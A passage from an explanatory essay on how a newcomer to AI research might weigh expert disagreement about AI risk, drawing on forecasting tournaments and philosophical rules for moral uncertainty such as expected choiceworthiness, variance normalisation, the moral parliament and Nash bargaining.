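Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores how well each person has reasoned. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), he defends a steadfast view, on which someone who has judged the evidence correctly need not adjust their view just because a peer has judged it badly. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he gives the peer's opinion some weight, but holds that the original evidence still counts and sometimes counts for more. The central question is whether good reasoning entitles you to stay confident when you can't show that you were the one who reasoned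 well except by repeating that reasoning.

A newcomer is usually not the experts' peer in these disputes. Elga's rule still applies, but under it newcomers should give their own hunch little weight and divide their confidence among the experts according to how reliable each one is. They don't know how reliable each one is, so they face Goldman's problem again. Elga also argues that opponents in a complex dispute, such as the one over abortion, rarely consider each other peers, because each thinks the other is wrong about many related matters. A safety researcher and a sceptic might dismiss each other on those grounds, but a newcomer with no firm views on the related matters can't use them to dismiss either one.

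Kelly's view may explain how an expert can reasonably keep a conclusion that other experts reject, but a newcomer who has not yet weighed the evidence has no conclusion to keep. The view is more useful on narrow points that the newcomer has checked. Someone who has rerun an experiment and found a bug in the code can reasonably trust that finding over the word of a famous author who hasn't checked the code.

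### Two attempts to bring forecasters together

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, partly to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The 169 participants, who were specialists and superforecasters, made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

The median AI specialist put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and of human extinction from AI at 3%. The median superforecaster put them at 2.13% and 0.38%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as one of the organisers explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

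Participants had incentives to share their best arguments and four months to discuss them, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. The researchers think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. In support, they note that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. However, one would expect the same pattern from someone who sincerely believes the danger is decades away.

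Critics wondered whether the two sides had engaged with each other's arguments. The institute's next project, in April and May 2023, gave a smaller group much more time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this "adversarial collaboration" in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In this kind of project, opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, mostly on recommendations from the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

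Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Opponents met in pairs on video calls every two weeks, usually with a moderator. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and detailed forecasts on four.

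The sceptics' median probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public responded to AI after the release of the language model GPT-4, so the debate explains only part of the fall. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

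Their answers to other questions help to show where they disagreed. All the figures in the table are medians.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
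| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups agreed that very capable AI is coming this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

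Events before 2030 are unlikely to close much of the gap. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by then that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

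The average is small partly because people often don't expect the answer that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question for someone who puts the risk at 25%. This person sees a 20% chance that the answer is "yes", which would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it is "no", which would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by these chances, the two estimates average to the current one (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). The most likely result is therefore a rise of less than five points.

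The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research, while sceptics wanted to see whether AI systems seek power in practice and whether new lethal technologies appear. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect their peers to respond to real news. Even so, this reliance on peers is a reason not to count members of the same group as independent witnesses.

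The project included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how debate would affect a typical researcher. A newcomer with no fixed view might learn much more from 31 hours of discussion than the participants did.

### Who has been right so far

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. They work because claims that only experts can assess at first can later become ones that anyone can check. In 2001, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see.

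The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first results from the 2022 tournament, covering the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The institute highlights four questions about AI progress: how well models would do on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI on these four questions, superforecasters by more.

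| What happened | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold level by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. This overstates the evidence, because multiplying treats the questions as independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one test than four, just as five followers' opinions add little to their leader's.

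Specialists did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Across all the questions, specialists working in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the whole group's median forecast improved accuracy considerably, which suggests consulting several people before looking for the single best one.

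The institute then checked whether more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, so a newcomer couldn't have used the scores to decide whether to believe the people who were worried or those who weren't. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The record is also thin, with 38 questions, many of them about other subjects, though more answers will come in 2030.

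The institute's expert panel, which began in 2025, adds some newer evidence. Its second wave included 277 experts, among them computer scientists, economists, and people who work in industry or at think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The panel also surveys superforecasters and the public.

In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the panel rated how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups more than halved in nine months, without any organised debate. Of the individual panel members, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

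One of the panel's forecasts can already be partly checked. METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert predicted that this length would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both groups' forecasts were probably too low, but they were too similar for this result to show which group forecasts better.

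AI models are now building forecasting track records too. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that one model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. In September, four leading models gave a median forecast of a 6% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by 2050, with individual forecasts ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. The panel's experts had said 2%. A newcomer shouldn't treat the four forecasts as independent, since the models learned from much of the same text. As with people, a model's success on short-range questions is also a limited guide to how well it forecasts long-range risk.

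### Why accuracy about AI progress says little about harms

Someone who predicted every benchmark score correctly could still be a poor guide to whether a project does good. The panel's experts and superforecasters expect nearly the same overall impact from AI by 2040, but they differ more about whether it will be positive. When the institute asked about the next 20 years in the United States, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. More experts (68.4%) than superforecasters (50.9%) thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

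Disputes about values never become exoteric in Goldman's sense, meaning that a novice could check who was right. People in Santa Fe in 2130 can check a predicted eclipse by looking, but no observation will show how much a safety researcher in 2026 should have cared about future generations compared with people already harmed by surveillance. Disputes about a project's effects are almost as hard to settle, because nobody will see what would have happened without it.

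Evidence of fast progress can also support opposing conclusions. Suppose the newcomer in the example decides that recent progress is twice as likely under "loss of control" or "lost benefits" as under "present harms". The three credences, in the order of the original table, would change from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to about 0.48, 0.21 and 0.30. The worldview under which the obedient-assistant method scores −40 and the one under which it scores +30 would both become more credible, and the first would still be 1.6 times as credible as the second. The factor of two is a guess, and someone can care most about present harms while expecting very fast progress, so the newcomer has little reason to abandon the original credences.

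A track record on questions closer to the project would be more useful. A newcomer could ask possible supervisors which earlier methods they expected companies to adopt, and whether the companies did. The newcomer could also ask a supervisor and a critic of the project to write down what they expect to happen within a year of publication, such as who will use the method and for what. Those predictions wouldn't settle which harms matter most, but the newcomer could check them without being an expert.

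## Rules for choosing when moral views conflict

The newcomer's credences are still 0.40 in "loss of control", 0.35 in "present harms" and 0.25 in "lost benefits". The newcomer can't choose a project from these credences alone, because a different project comes first under each worldview. Philosophers call this problem moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what matters or what is right rather than about facts. Most of the rules they propose use choiceworthiness, which is how strongly a moral view favours an option when all of that view's reasons are considered. The scores in the payoff table can represent choiceworthiness here. However, the three worldviews also include beliefs about facts, which matters for some of the rules.

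### Whether moral uncertainty should guide action

Almost everyone agrees that people should allow for uncertainty about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case by Frank Jackson. A doctor can give a patient with a skin complaint one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of the other two will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which. The doctor should prescribe drug A, even knowing that it isn't the best of the three.

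Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman argue that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on their beliefs about the facts, but not on their beliefs about moral principles. Weatherson thinks that people who hedge between moral theories care about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, when they should care about the people affected. He calls this a kind of fetishism. Harman argues that if our duties depended on our moral beliefs, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it doesn't.

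In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer with a moral version of the drug case. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, and splitting it would give them 49 each. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

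Splitting the vial is worth 49 if Charlotte's welfare doesn't count and 98 if it does. The best option is worth 50 in the first case and 100 in the second, so Susan can be certain that splitting is slightly wrong. But splitting still seems sensible, because either alternative risks a grave wrong. If so, there is a sense of "ought" that depends on moral beliefs. On fetishism, MacAskill and colleagues think a good person cares both about the people affected and about whether she is treating them wrongly.

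Harman's point doesn't necessarily count against this, because someone can act reasonably on their beliefs and still deserve blame for holding them. Her view and Weatherson's also give a newcomer little practical help, because a person who doesn't know which moral principles are true can't follow advice to act on the true ones.

Weatherson also objects that if we need a rule for uncertainty about morality, we presumably need another for uncertainty about that rule, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Andrew Sepielli argues that it may be better to allow for some of our uncertainties than for none. Philip Trammell shows that, under moderately strong assumptions, the competing rules converge on the same ranking after enough steps.

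### Following the most credible worldview

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to act on the view with the highest credence and ignore the others. The newcomer gives the most credence to "loss of control", under which the interpretability tool scores highest, so under this rule the newcomer should build the tool. The rule is easy to apply and does not require comparing scores across worldviews.

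The trouble is that the rule's answer depends on how finely the newcomer divides the worldviews. Suppose they notice that "loss of control" covers two views, one about AI systems seizing power and one about people gradually handing it over, and they give each a credence of 0.20. "Present harms" is now the favourite, at 0.35, so the rule selects the audit, even though the newcomer has learned nothing about AI or morality.

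Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed that two moral theories count as versions of the same one only if a person is certain they will never face a choice on which the two disagree. MacAskill and colleagues object that such a strict test leaves people with a vast number of theories. Someone's favourite might then have a credence of 2% while 98 closely related rivals, with 1% each, all oppose what it recommends. Gustafsson has since given up the rule of following one's favourite theory, but for a different reason. The rule can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than another available series, according to every theory the person takes seriously.

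A related rule, My Favourite Option, is to choose the option most likely to be best. The tool has a 0.40 chance of being best, the audit 0.35 and the assistant method 0.25, so the tool is again the choice. Dividing "loss of control" in two doesn't change this as long as the tool ranks first under both halves.

Both rules ignore how much is at stake. Suppose the newcomer could extend the interpretability tool so that it also helps people contest automated decisions, and the extended tool scores +50, +15 and +10, in the order of the table. The newcomer would reject it under both rules, because under each worldview at least one of the original projects scores higher. Yet compared with the original tool, it loses only 10 units under "loss of control" and gains 20 under "present harms" and 5 under "lost benefits". Philosophers call choices like Susan's Jackson cases, and a rule that considers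 only first places handles them badly.

### Weighing credence against stakes

MacAskill and colleagues defend a rule that takes the stakes into account, maximising expected choiceworthiness. You multiply each score by the credence in that worldview, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. For the tool, the sum is:

0.40 × 60 + 0.35 × (−5) + 0.25 × 5 = 24 − 1.75 + 1.25 = 23.5

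| Project | Loss of control (0.40) | Present harms (0.35) | Lost benefits (0.25) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant method | −40 | −5 | +30 | −10.25 |
| Audit | +2 | +20 | −2 | 7.3 |
| Interpretability tool | +60 | −5 | +5 | 23.5 |
| Replication study | +1 | +2 | +2 | 1.6 |

The tool wins easily and would stay ahead of the audit unless its score under "loss of control" fell below 19.5. The extended tool, if it were available, would win with 27.75.

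The main argument for this rule is an analogy with ordinary uncertainty. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that we don't use one decision theory for the weather and another for elections, so a separate one for morality would need further justification. He also shows how the rule can override a person's favourite theory. In his example, a lottery winner has a credence of 0.6 in a special duty to family and 0.4 in a duty to do the most good. On the family view, giving to relatives is slightly better than giving to a malaria charity (60 against 40). On the other view, the charity is far better (1,000 against 10). The rule favours the charity, because its expected choiceworthiness is 424 and the family's is 40.

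The newcomer must use the same credences for every project. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that some methods that let credences shift with context can lead people to choose an option that every theory ranks below another available option. Suppose a weaker version of the extended tool scored +45, +12 and +8, lower than the full version in every column. Someone who considered only loss of control when judging the weaker version, and only present harms when judging the full one, would compare the weaker version's 45 with the full version's 15 and choose the weaker version.

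### Comparing scores across worldviews

The calculation assumes that the table's columns share a common scale, but nothing in the worldviews justifies this. Under a single moral theory, one difference in value can be twice as large as another, but the size of the unit is a convention, like the size of a degree of temperature, and each theory may have its own. If a unit under "present harms" were worth more than about 2.9 times a unit in the other two columns, the audit would overtake the tool.

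One way to set an exchange rate is to find something that two theories value equally. This works when someone is certain that welfare matters and unsure only whether beauty matters too, because a unit of welfare can have the same value either way. It often fails when the theories differ more deeply. Utilitarians usually aim to maximise total welfare, while prioritarians give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. MacAskill and colleagues consider a drug that gives someone nine more years of life. A utilitarian counts nine units of value. A prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length counts one unit if the person is 16 (√25 − √16), so the exchange rate is 9 to 1. If the person is 64, the prioritarian counts only about 0.54 units and the rate is about 16.5 to 1, so no single rate fits both patients.

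When there is no true exchange rate, MacAskill and colleagues recommend giving each theory "equal say" through variance normalisation. You rescale the scores so that they are equally spread out under every theory:

rescaled score = (score − mean score) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Under "loss of control", the mean is (−40 + 2 + 60 + 1) ÷ 4 = 5.75. The squared distances from it average 1,268.19, so the standard deviation is 35.61. The last column of the table is the sum of the rescaled scores, each weighted by credence.

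| | Loss of control | Present harms | Lost benefits | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.75 | 3 | 8.75 | |
| Standard deviation | 35.61 | 10.22 | 12.52 | |
| Assistant method | −1.285 | −0.783 | +1.698 | −0.36 |
| Audit | −0.105 | +1.663 | −0.859 | **0.33** |
| Interpretability tool | +1.523 | −0.783 | −0.300 | 0.26 |
| Replication study | −0.133 | −0.098 | −0.539 | −0.22 |

The audit's total is 0.40 × (−0.105) + 0.35 × 1.663 + 0.25 × (−0.859) = 0.33. The tool's total is 0.40 × 1.523 + 0.35 × (−0.783) + 0.25 × (−0.300) = 0.26. The audit now wins, although the credences and original scores are the same, so the result depends on how the newcomer compares the scales. Rescaling has made each unit under "present harms" worth about 3.5 units under "loss of control" (35.61 ÷ 10.22), which is more than enough for the audit to win.

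The case for using the standard deviation is that it measures how far a theory is from indifference. A theory that scores all the options equally can't affect the choice, and the more its scores differ, the more influence it has. Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed making the gap between the best and worst options the same for every theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this gives too much influence to theories that put nearly every option at one extreme or the other. For theories that rank options without measuring how much better one is than another, the Borda rule scores each option by the number of options below it in the ranking minus the number above it. The table compares all four methods on the newcomer's choice, but scores can be compared only within a column.

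| Project | Original units | Equal gap between best and worst | Equal standard deviation | Rankings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant method | −10.25 | 0.25 | −0.36 | −1.15 |
| Audit | 7.3 | **0.52** | **0.33** | 0.70 |
| Interpretability tool | **23.5** | 0.45 | 0.26 | **0.75** |
| Replication study | 1.6 | 0.29 | −0.22 | −0.30 |

Small changes to the list of options can overturn the audit's win under variance normalisation. If the newcomer drops the assistant method, which hardly seems relevant because it came last, the remaining scores under "lost benefits" run only from −2 to +5. The rule stretches them to the same spread as the other worldviews' scores, and the tool wins by 0.50 to −0.12. The tool also wins, by 0.31 to 0.20, if the newcomer keeps all four projects but lists two equally good versions of the audit as separate options.

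To handle duplicates, MacAskill and colleagues would give each option a size, so that two versions of the audit share the weight of one. They accept that dropping an option can change the winner, because the alternative is to measure the spread over every conceivable option, which nobody could do in practice. They prefer the shorter list only tentatively. A newcomer who uses this rule should at least check whether adding or removing a few projects changes the answer.

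Some moral views don't rank all the options. Someone might think, for example, that a loss of privacy can't be compared with a loss of skill. MacAskill and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with every set of numbers that fits the comparisons the view does allow. One option is then better than another only if it has the higher expected choiceworthiness under every set. This works if there are few gaps, but it is harder to apply to a view that allows almost no comparisons. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01% to a view on which one person's welfare can never be compared with another's. Almost any numbers fit that view, including some so large that preventing one person's headache outweighs saving a hundred other people. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we have no reason to put those numbers on the same scale as utilitarian ones. If the two views'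 numbers are rescaled to have an equal spread, a view with a credence of 0.01% has almost no influence.

Makins would avoid the need for an exchange rate by asking how much you would want an option if the theory were true, since one person's desires are already on a single scale. A newcomer could fill in the payoff table this way, but the numbers would then reflect how much they care as well as how much is at stake. Someone who wouldn't care about surveillance even if convinced it was the worst harm would put small numbers in that column. Makins accepts this because his rule is about pursuing one's aims effectively, and he agrees that the aims themselves may deserve moral criticism.

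### When an extreme view takes over

A stakes-sensitive rule can let a view the newcomer barely believes determine their choice. Suppose they add a fourth worldview with a credence of 0.001. On this view, the interpretability tool will give a company false confidence in a system that then wipes out all future generations. The tool scores −50,000, and the other projects score 0. The new worldview lowers the tool's expected choiceworthiness by 50, from about 23.5 to −26.5, so the audit now ranks first. Someone else could imagine an equally unlikely story in which the tool saves all future generations. The choice would then depend on which of two tiny credences was slightly larger, and nobody can estimate them that precisely.

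An absolute prohibition causes an even worse problem if violating it counts as infinitely bad, because any credence above zero in the prohibition then decides the choice. MacAskill and colleagues point out that people should probably also give some credence to opposite prohibitions. Expected choiceworthiness is then undefined, so the rule gives no answer. They suggest treating absolute prohibitions as views that rank options without measuring how much better one is than another, so the Borda rule would apply to them.

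Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, because a tiny chance of a vast reward can dominate those decisions too, and whatever solves the problem there should solve it here. That is fair, but nobody has found a satisfactory solution for uncertainty about facts either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two common proposals. One is to ignore very small probabilities, but this requires an arbitrary cut-off, and small risks that everyone ignores can add up to a large one. The other is to put an upper limit on value, but then saving additional lives eventually counts for almost nothing.

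Variance normalisation limits the influence of extreme views. With four equally weighted options, every rescaled score falls between −1.73 and 1.73, so a worldview with a credence of 0.001 can change a project's total by less than 0.002. However, an early-career researcher who uses this method has to ignore the claim that the stakes are enormous, even if it is true.

### The moral parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. You imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The newcomer's parliament has 40 delegates for "loss of control", 35 for "present harms" and 25 for "lost benefits". The delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises before they vote.

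The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This belief gives a large party a reason to bargain with a small one, which might win the draw. Because no lottery is held, a project with very little support can't be chosen by luck. Newberry and Ord say we can stipulate that the delegates never find this out.

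Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has a credence of 40% that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs' welfare also matters but clams' doesn't, 10% that all animals' welfare matters, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. Under My Favourite Theory she would order the pie, and under My Favourite Option the linguine. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, because none of them strongly objects to it.

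If the newcomer's delegates can't agree, each group votes for its favourite project, and its members can calculate what the supposed lottery is worth to them:

- Loss of control: 0.40 × 60 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × (−40) = 14.7
- Present harms: 0.40 × (−5) + 0.35 × 20 + 0.25 × (−5) = 3.75
- Lost benefits: 0.40 × 5 + 0.35 × (−2) + 0.25 × 30 = 8.8

None of the four projects would satisfy all three groups better than the lottery. Every group prefers the lottery even to the replication study, which seems a natural compromise but scores only 1, 2 and 2. The tool therefore wins with 40 votes. If somebody proposed the extended tool, which scores 50, 15 and 10, all the delegates would prefer it to the lottery and should agree to it.

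Voting can produce circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The newcomer's parliament happens to avoid this because the tool would beat each of the other projects in a head-to-head vote. Newberry and Ord still consider the possibility a major theoretical defect. They also admit that the method is only partly specified, and that finding the ideal rules for the parliament may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government. Two people with the same credences could easily imagine different bargains.

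### Dividing time by credence

Another approach is to give each worldview a share of the newcomer's time. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) starts with a donor torn between a deworming programme abroad and soup kitchens at home. Many people think the donor should split the money in proportion to the donor's credence in each worldview, but maximising expected choiceworthiness usually requires giving everything to one cause.

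If the newcomer divides the year proportionally, she spends about 21 weeks on the tool, 18 on the audit and 13 on the assistant method. If a project's value grows steadily with the time spent on it, the year is worth 14.7, 3.75 and 8.8 under the three worldviews, the same as the lottery. All three values are positive and higher than the replication study's.

The weakness of this plan is the 13 weeks on the assistant method, which one of the worldviews treats as gravely harmful. Moving those weeks to the tool would raise the total under "loss of control" from 14.7 to 39.7, leave the total under "present harms" unchanged, and lower the total under "lost benefits" from 8.8 to 2.55. The expected choiceworthiness of the proportional year is only 9.4, compared with 23.5 for a year spent entirely on the tool. Someone who thinks it wrong to cause serious harm, even alongside greater good, has a further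 reason to reject the plan.

Kaczmarek and colleagues recognise that simply splitting money between moral views can go badly wrong. They imagine a donor torn between a view on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. Half the money would go to a fertility charity and half to contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Yet both views favour malaria nets over achieving nothing. They propose imagining a representative for each view, who owns a proportional share of the money and can make deals. Here, the representatives would agree to spend everything on nets.

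The newcomer's representatives cannot make such a deal, because any other mix of the four projects that would make one of them better off would make another worse off. A new option could make a deal possible. Suppose the newcomer could release the assistant method only to vetted hospitals and laboratories, and this limited release scores −5, 0 and +24. The representative for "lost benefits" would prefer a week spent on open publication to a week spent on the limited release, but might accept the limited release in return for more weeks.

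To predict the terms, Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement:

(loss of control − 14.7) × (present harms − 3.75) × (lost benefits − 8.8)

The solution is to spend about 37% of the year on the limited release and divide the rest almost equally between the tool and the audit. The year then scores about 17.6, 4.7 and 9.9 under the three worldviews, an improvement under each. Finding this deal doesn't require an exchange rate between worldviews. Multiplying every score under one worldview by 1,000 would multiply the product by 1,000 but leave the best deal the same, so a worldview doesn't gain influence merely because it assigns higher stakes.

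The result depends on what happens if the representatives fail to agree. In a 2022 fellowship paper for the Happier Lives Institute, Harry Lloyd describes a donor with 60% credence in a view that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If the alternative to agreement is a lottery for the whole sum, and the global health view is averse to risk, its representative will accept less money to avoid the chance of getting none. In Lloyd's example, global health gets half the money. If each view instead starts with a share of the money equal to its credence, global health keeps its 60%. Lloyd sees no reason why a view's attitude to risk should reduce its influence.

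Many choices can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a person with 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% that they must not. If the representatives received lottery tickets in proportion to these credences, there would be a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds that plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to choose the option most likely to win the lottery. Under that rule, a newcomer who can take on only one of the four original projects would choose the tool. Research is often hard to divide even when the researcher's time isn't, since 13 weeks may be too short to produce a method that works.

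The outcome can also depend on which choices are made together. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. One of her moral views gives much more weight to the first decision, and the other to the second. If she makes the decisions together, the representatives of these views can trade, so that each view prevails on the decision it weighs more heavily, but if she makes them separately, the representatives have nothing to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest bundling whatever choices a person can actually make at one time. For a newcomer, that might mean choosing a project and planning how to publish it together.

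### Worldviews that mix facts with values

The theories in these examples differ mostly on values, while the newcomer's worldviews also differ on facts. Several of the rules lead to different choices once the newcomer separates factual disagreements from disagreements about values.

Suppose they decide that people who hold the "loss of control" view and people who hold the "present harms" view care about the same things, and disagree only about whether AI systems are likely to escape human control. The two columns are then already on one scale, and the credences of 0.40 and 0.35 are ordinary probabilities. The usual procedure is to average the two columns first, weighted by those probabilities. On the combined view, the tool scores (0.40 × 60 − 0.35 × 5) ÷ 0.75 = 29.7, and the audit scores 10.4.

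The newcomer now has two moral views, one with a credence of 0.75 and "lost benefits" with 0.25. Variance normalisation gives the tool a score of 0.91 and the audit 0.02, so the audit no longer wins. Giving moral theories equal say makes sense when they have no common scale, but doing the same in a factual dispute would discard information about how much is at stake.

Proportional shares change as well. The combined view's representative would spend 75% of the year on the tool, and the audit would get no time. The case for splitting is also weaker when the uncertainty is factual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, always betting on heads wins 60% of bets. Betting on heads a random 60% of the time, and on tails otherwise, wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Kaczmarek and colleagues mention that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, divides money between worldviews that combine moral and factual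 positions. Such a funder may have other good reasons to diversify, but the argument from moral uncertainty covers only the moral part of the disagreement between its worldviews.

Evidence can also help resolve factual disputes. If the newcomer became convinced that better assistants don't speed up dangerous work, and changed the assistant method's score from −40 to +10, its expected choiceworthiness would rise from −10.25 to 9.75, putting it above the audit but still below the tool. That change would make more difference to the project than any choice of rule.

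Treating moral and factual beliefs separately isn't always safe, because they may be linked. Abelard Podgorski has shown that, when they are, people who ignore their own moral beliefs, as Weatherson and Harman recommend, will sometimes choose an option they are certain is morally worse. Suppose a newcomer thinks two possibilities are equally likely: either AI progress is slow and only people alive today matter, or progress is fast and future generations matter too. Project Y is better than project X by 1 unit in both cases. X would be better by 10 if progress were fast and only people alive today mattered, but the newcomer has ruled that combination out.

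Now suppose that only people alive today in fact matter. On Weatherson and Harman's view, the newcomer should combine that principle with their own 50% credence in fast progress. Y then scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5, so they should choose X, even though they are certain that Y is better. To avoid this result, a newcomer should assign credences to combinations of facts and values, such as "progress is fast and future generations matter", and score each project under each combination.

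## Robustness across worldviews and the problem of cluelessness

The rules for moral uncertainty all start from the newcomer's credences, but it would be hard to justify a credence of 0.40 in "loss of control" over one of 0.30. A government agency deciding whether to build a reservoir has a similar problem, because climate scientists can't give it probabilities for rainfall in 2070 that everyone accepts. Policy analysts call it deep uncertainty when people cannot agree on the probabilities, on how actions lead to outcomes, or on how to value the outcomes. Someone choosing a first project in AI research may face all three kinds of disagreement.

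### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

In the early 1990s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, began developing robust decision making, a method for such problems. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) suggests that planners ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. The method still relies heavily on computers, but its aim is to make better decisions rather than better predictions (Lempert, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, 2019).

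The analysts start with a plan that somebody is seriously considering. They run it through a computer model many times, changing the assumptions about rainfall, prices or population each time, and search the results for the conditions under which the plan fails. Then they revise the plan to handle those conditions and test it again. The revised plan is often adaptive, meaning it sets out what to do now and which later observations should lead to a change. Nobody has to agree on probabilities at the start. They matter mainly at the end, when people decide whether a failure is likely enough to be worth preventing.

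A robust option does acceptably well on every worldview taken seriously, even if it is best on none. The newcomer has three columns of invented numbers instead of thousands of simulated futures, but can still look for each project's failures before considering how likely they are. They could also ask someone who holds each worldview to fill in its column. Lempert (2025) stresses in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that experts, decision-makers and the public should work out robust solutions together.

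### Worst cases, regrets and signs

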